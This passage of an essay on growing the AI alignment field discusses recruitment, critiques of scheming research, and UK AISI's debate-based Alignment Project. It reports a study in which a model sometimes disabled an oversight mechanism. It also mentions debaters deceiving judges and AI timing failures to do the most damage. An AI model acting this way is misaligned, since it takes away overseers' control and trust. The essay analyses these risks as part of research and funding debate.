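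Soares grants that some approaches take less time than others, which can make the number of researchers matter again. If each core worker has a 1% chance of an idea that would succeed within ten years, the chance that at least one has such an idea is about 63% with 100 people and 77% with 145. A reader had once simulated a similar situation, in which a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, and found that the best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of people trying. The reader agreed that Soares would still be right if every idea needed some minimum number of years.

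The results of the field's growth so far are hard to interpret, and two LessWrong commenters judged the same body of research differently. One had become pessimistic partly because so little had come from increasing the number of people working on alignment about a hundredfold. The other replied that the past ten years looked like a decent start if the field had a hundred years to finish.

Some readers thought Soares was partly describing a habit. One said people on LessWrong would rather reinvent an idea in their own terms than build on someone else's, because it is more fun and wins more approval. In academia, a reviewer would usually force them to build on the earlier work. If that is right, a broader field might help researchers on the core problem build on each other's work.

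### What a narrow field misses

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts from March 2023 to February 2024, eight of whom called the field too insular. Some wanted more contact with academia or with AI ethics. Others complained about jargon, or said that the field's mathematicians and computer scientists undervalued other subjects. The interviewer had sought a range of opinions and could not interview anyone from MIRI, so eight out of 17 is not an estimate of how common the view is.

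One of the 17, Gillian Hadfield, said that safety researchers tend to treat human values as a set of rules on which everyone can agree, while social scientists see rules as something people constantly work out through their behaviour. Her example was the many old signs that still tell people to wear a mask or stand six feet apart. Nearly everyone knows that these rules no longer apply, except perhaps in a hospital. An AI that obeyed every sign would badly misunderstand what people want, and a more capable AI with the same misunderstanding would only enforce the outdated rules more effectively.

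Insularity can also damage the evidence for the danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children noted down the most impressive moments and interpreted them as language.

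Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. The record was consistent with a more mundane explanation, that Nim had learned that making lots of signs brought food.

Summerfield and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found similar faults in research on scheming. The studies relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and clear theories, and described models in terms of human motives. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell how much of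 this behavior came from the model and how much from the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

Fear of catastrophe can make such faults easier to miss, but Terrace was also committed to his project. He had hoped that Nim would one day interpret for him among wild chimpanzees in Africa, and he still found the mistake because he kept complete records and checked them. A small, committed group can correct itself if it has habits like these, and people trained in psychology are one source of them. The group has a lot to lose if it misses such faults, since funders withdrew from ape language research altogether after Terrace published.

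Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They reject the view that AI safety is mainly about disasters from future systems, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. They would also reject a separate discipline for such disasters under a name like "AGI safety". They argue that a field's boundaries matter because they influence what researchers read, how the field sets its priorities and which experts politicians consult. They expect that judging all projects on their merits would reduce harm more than sorting them by type of harm.

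Critics of dilution can accept most of this and still object, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini measure success by the total harm from AI, while the critics measure it by progress on one problem. Core work should rank very high in a fair comparison if extinction is as likely as Yudkowsky thinks, but a committee comparing a theory about superintelligence with an audit of a company's hiring software would probably choose the audit because its results are easier to assess.

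Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make an argument that should matter more to the critics. They warn that tying AI safety to extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false idea of the field, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. If so, mentioning catastrophe when recruiting loses the field allies as well as recruits. The warning is plausible, but their review doesn't test it. They found a great deal of safety research unrelated to extinction, which doesn't show that talk of extinction kept anyone away.

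### Keeping a core while the field grows

A field can let anyone join and still keep a place where core researchers judge each other's work, as the Alignment Forum tries to do. According to Transformer, new members have to earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong, and having a job in alignment is not enough. This solves the problem of the three random reviewers. But it also lets existing members decide what good research is, so if they share a mistake, the people most likely to point it out may not get in. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave him several reasons for not publishing in academic venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

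Employers and funders can also be selective. A forum commenter suggested that the field ally readily with other disciplines but be strict about what it funds, so that it could be friendly to AI ethics without funding all of it. In practice, those doing the selecting often choose people they know. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. But selecting for fear of catastrophe also has a drawback, according to Richard Ngo, who in the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews listed favouring worried people for jobs and grants among the habits that make the movement look as if it is seeking power.

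Selection also works poorly when few applicants are suitable. Imagine that an interviewer meets the 900 people who answered the reticent pitch and accepts 80% of the 45 who would do core work and 10% of the other 855. The interviewer would hire 36 core workers and about 86 others, so seven in ten of the new staff would work on something else. Choosing with the same accuracy from the 75 people who answered the open pitch, the interviewer would hire 36 core workers and only three others, because most of the people who would work on something else would not have applied.

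Funders can avoid judging people's motives by choosing the problems themselves. The alignment team at UK AISI set out a plan for doing this in May 2025. It thought researchers gravitate to problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, partly because they can't tell which ones the rest of the field most needs solved. So the team starts with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI is safe, and looks for gaps in the argument.

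One sketch concerns debate, a training method in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a less capable judge. A developer who relied on it would have to show that:

- the systems have learned to play the debate game well
- playing it well means giving correct answers
- the systems will behave in much the same way after release
- correct answers most of the time are enough for safety

The second claim has a known gap. A dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find. A complexity theorist, who studies how much work such tasks require, could look for debate rules that prevent this without having any opinion about extinction or even knowing the rest of the safety case.

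UK AISI's account is nearly the reverse of Soares's. It wrote that most of its questions do not depend on progress on the others, and that existing problems alone could occupy about ten times as many theorists. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Soares was describing people who are each searching for an approach, whereas UK AISI had already chosen one, debate, and divided up the work. If debate fails, some of that work will have been wasted, though one reader who expected it to fail thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway.

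In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund to pay outside specialists for this kind of research. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the questions by discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own. UK AISI suggests, for example, that game theorists investigate whether debate would turn out differently if they modelled the debaters' limits as something other than a shortage of computing power. The institute told LessWrong readers that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the safety community underrated.

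UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the fund grew to £27 million. The listed criteria for the first proposals were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and did not include fear of catastrophe. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to study how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded after he became worried about extinction, also received a grant.

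*The Alignment Project*, UK AISI's invitation to researchers, warns that people may be unable to understand or control future systems, "with profound implications for global safety and security", but it does not mention extinction. It also offers each team an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. These discussions could be more useful than a blunter warning, because a specialist who knows that AI might kill everyone can still solve the wrong version of a problem.

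In the invented example's terms, the Alignment Project tries to raise the 5% directly, by posing core problems that people unconcerned about catastrophe would enjoy. The people who choose the problems then carry most of the responsibility. UK AISI gives an example of what they have to watch for. A theorist might prove that a training method produces correct answers in all but a tiny fraction of cases. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI could time them to do the most damage. The theorist would have done the job properly, but someone who understood the core difficulty would still have to notice that the proof left this out.

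UK AISI also wants to know which subproblems people can safely hand over to AI systems. If AI can solve many of them, the field will gain less from recruiting hundreds of specialists and depend more on the few people who can pose the right problems and check how the answers fit together.

The fund may not last. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and UK AISI expected it to open that summer. The institute has since closed applications and said a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it plans other academic grants. Economists and complexity theorists can return to established careers when their grants run out, so the number of teams still working on alignment in a few years will be a better measure of the project than the number that applied.
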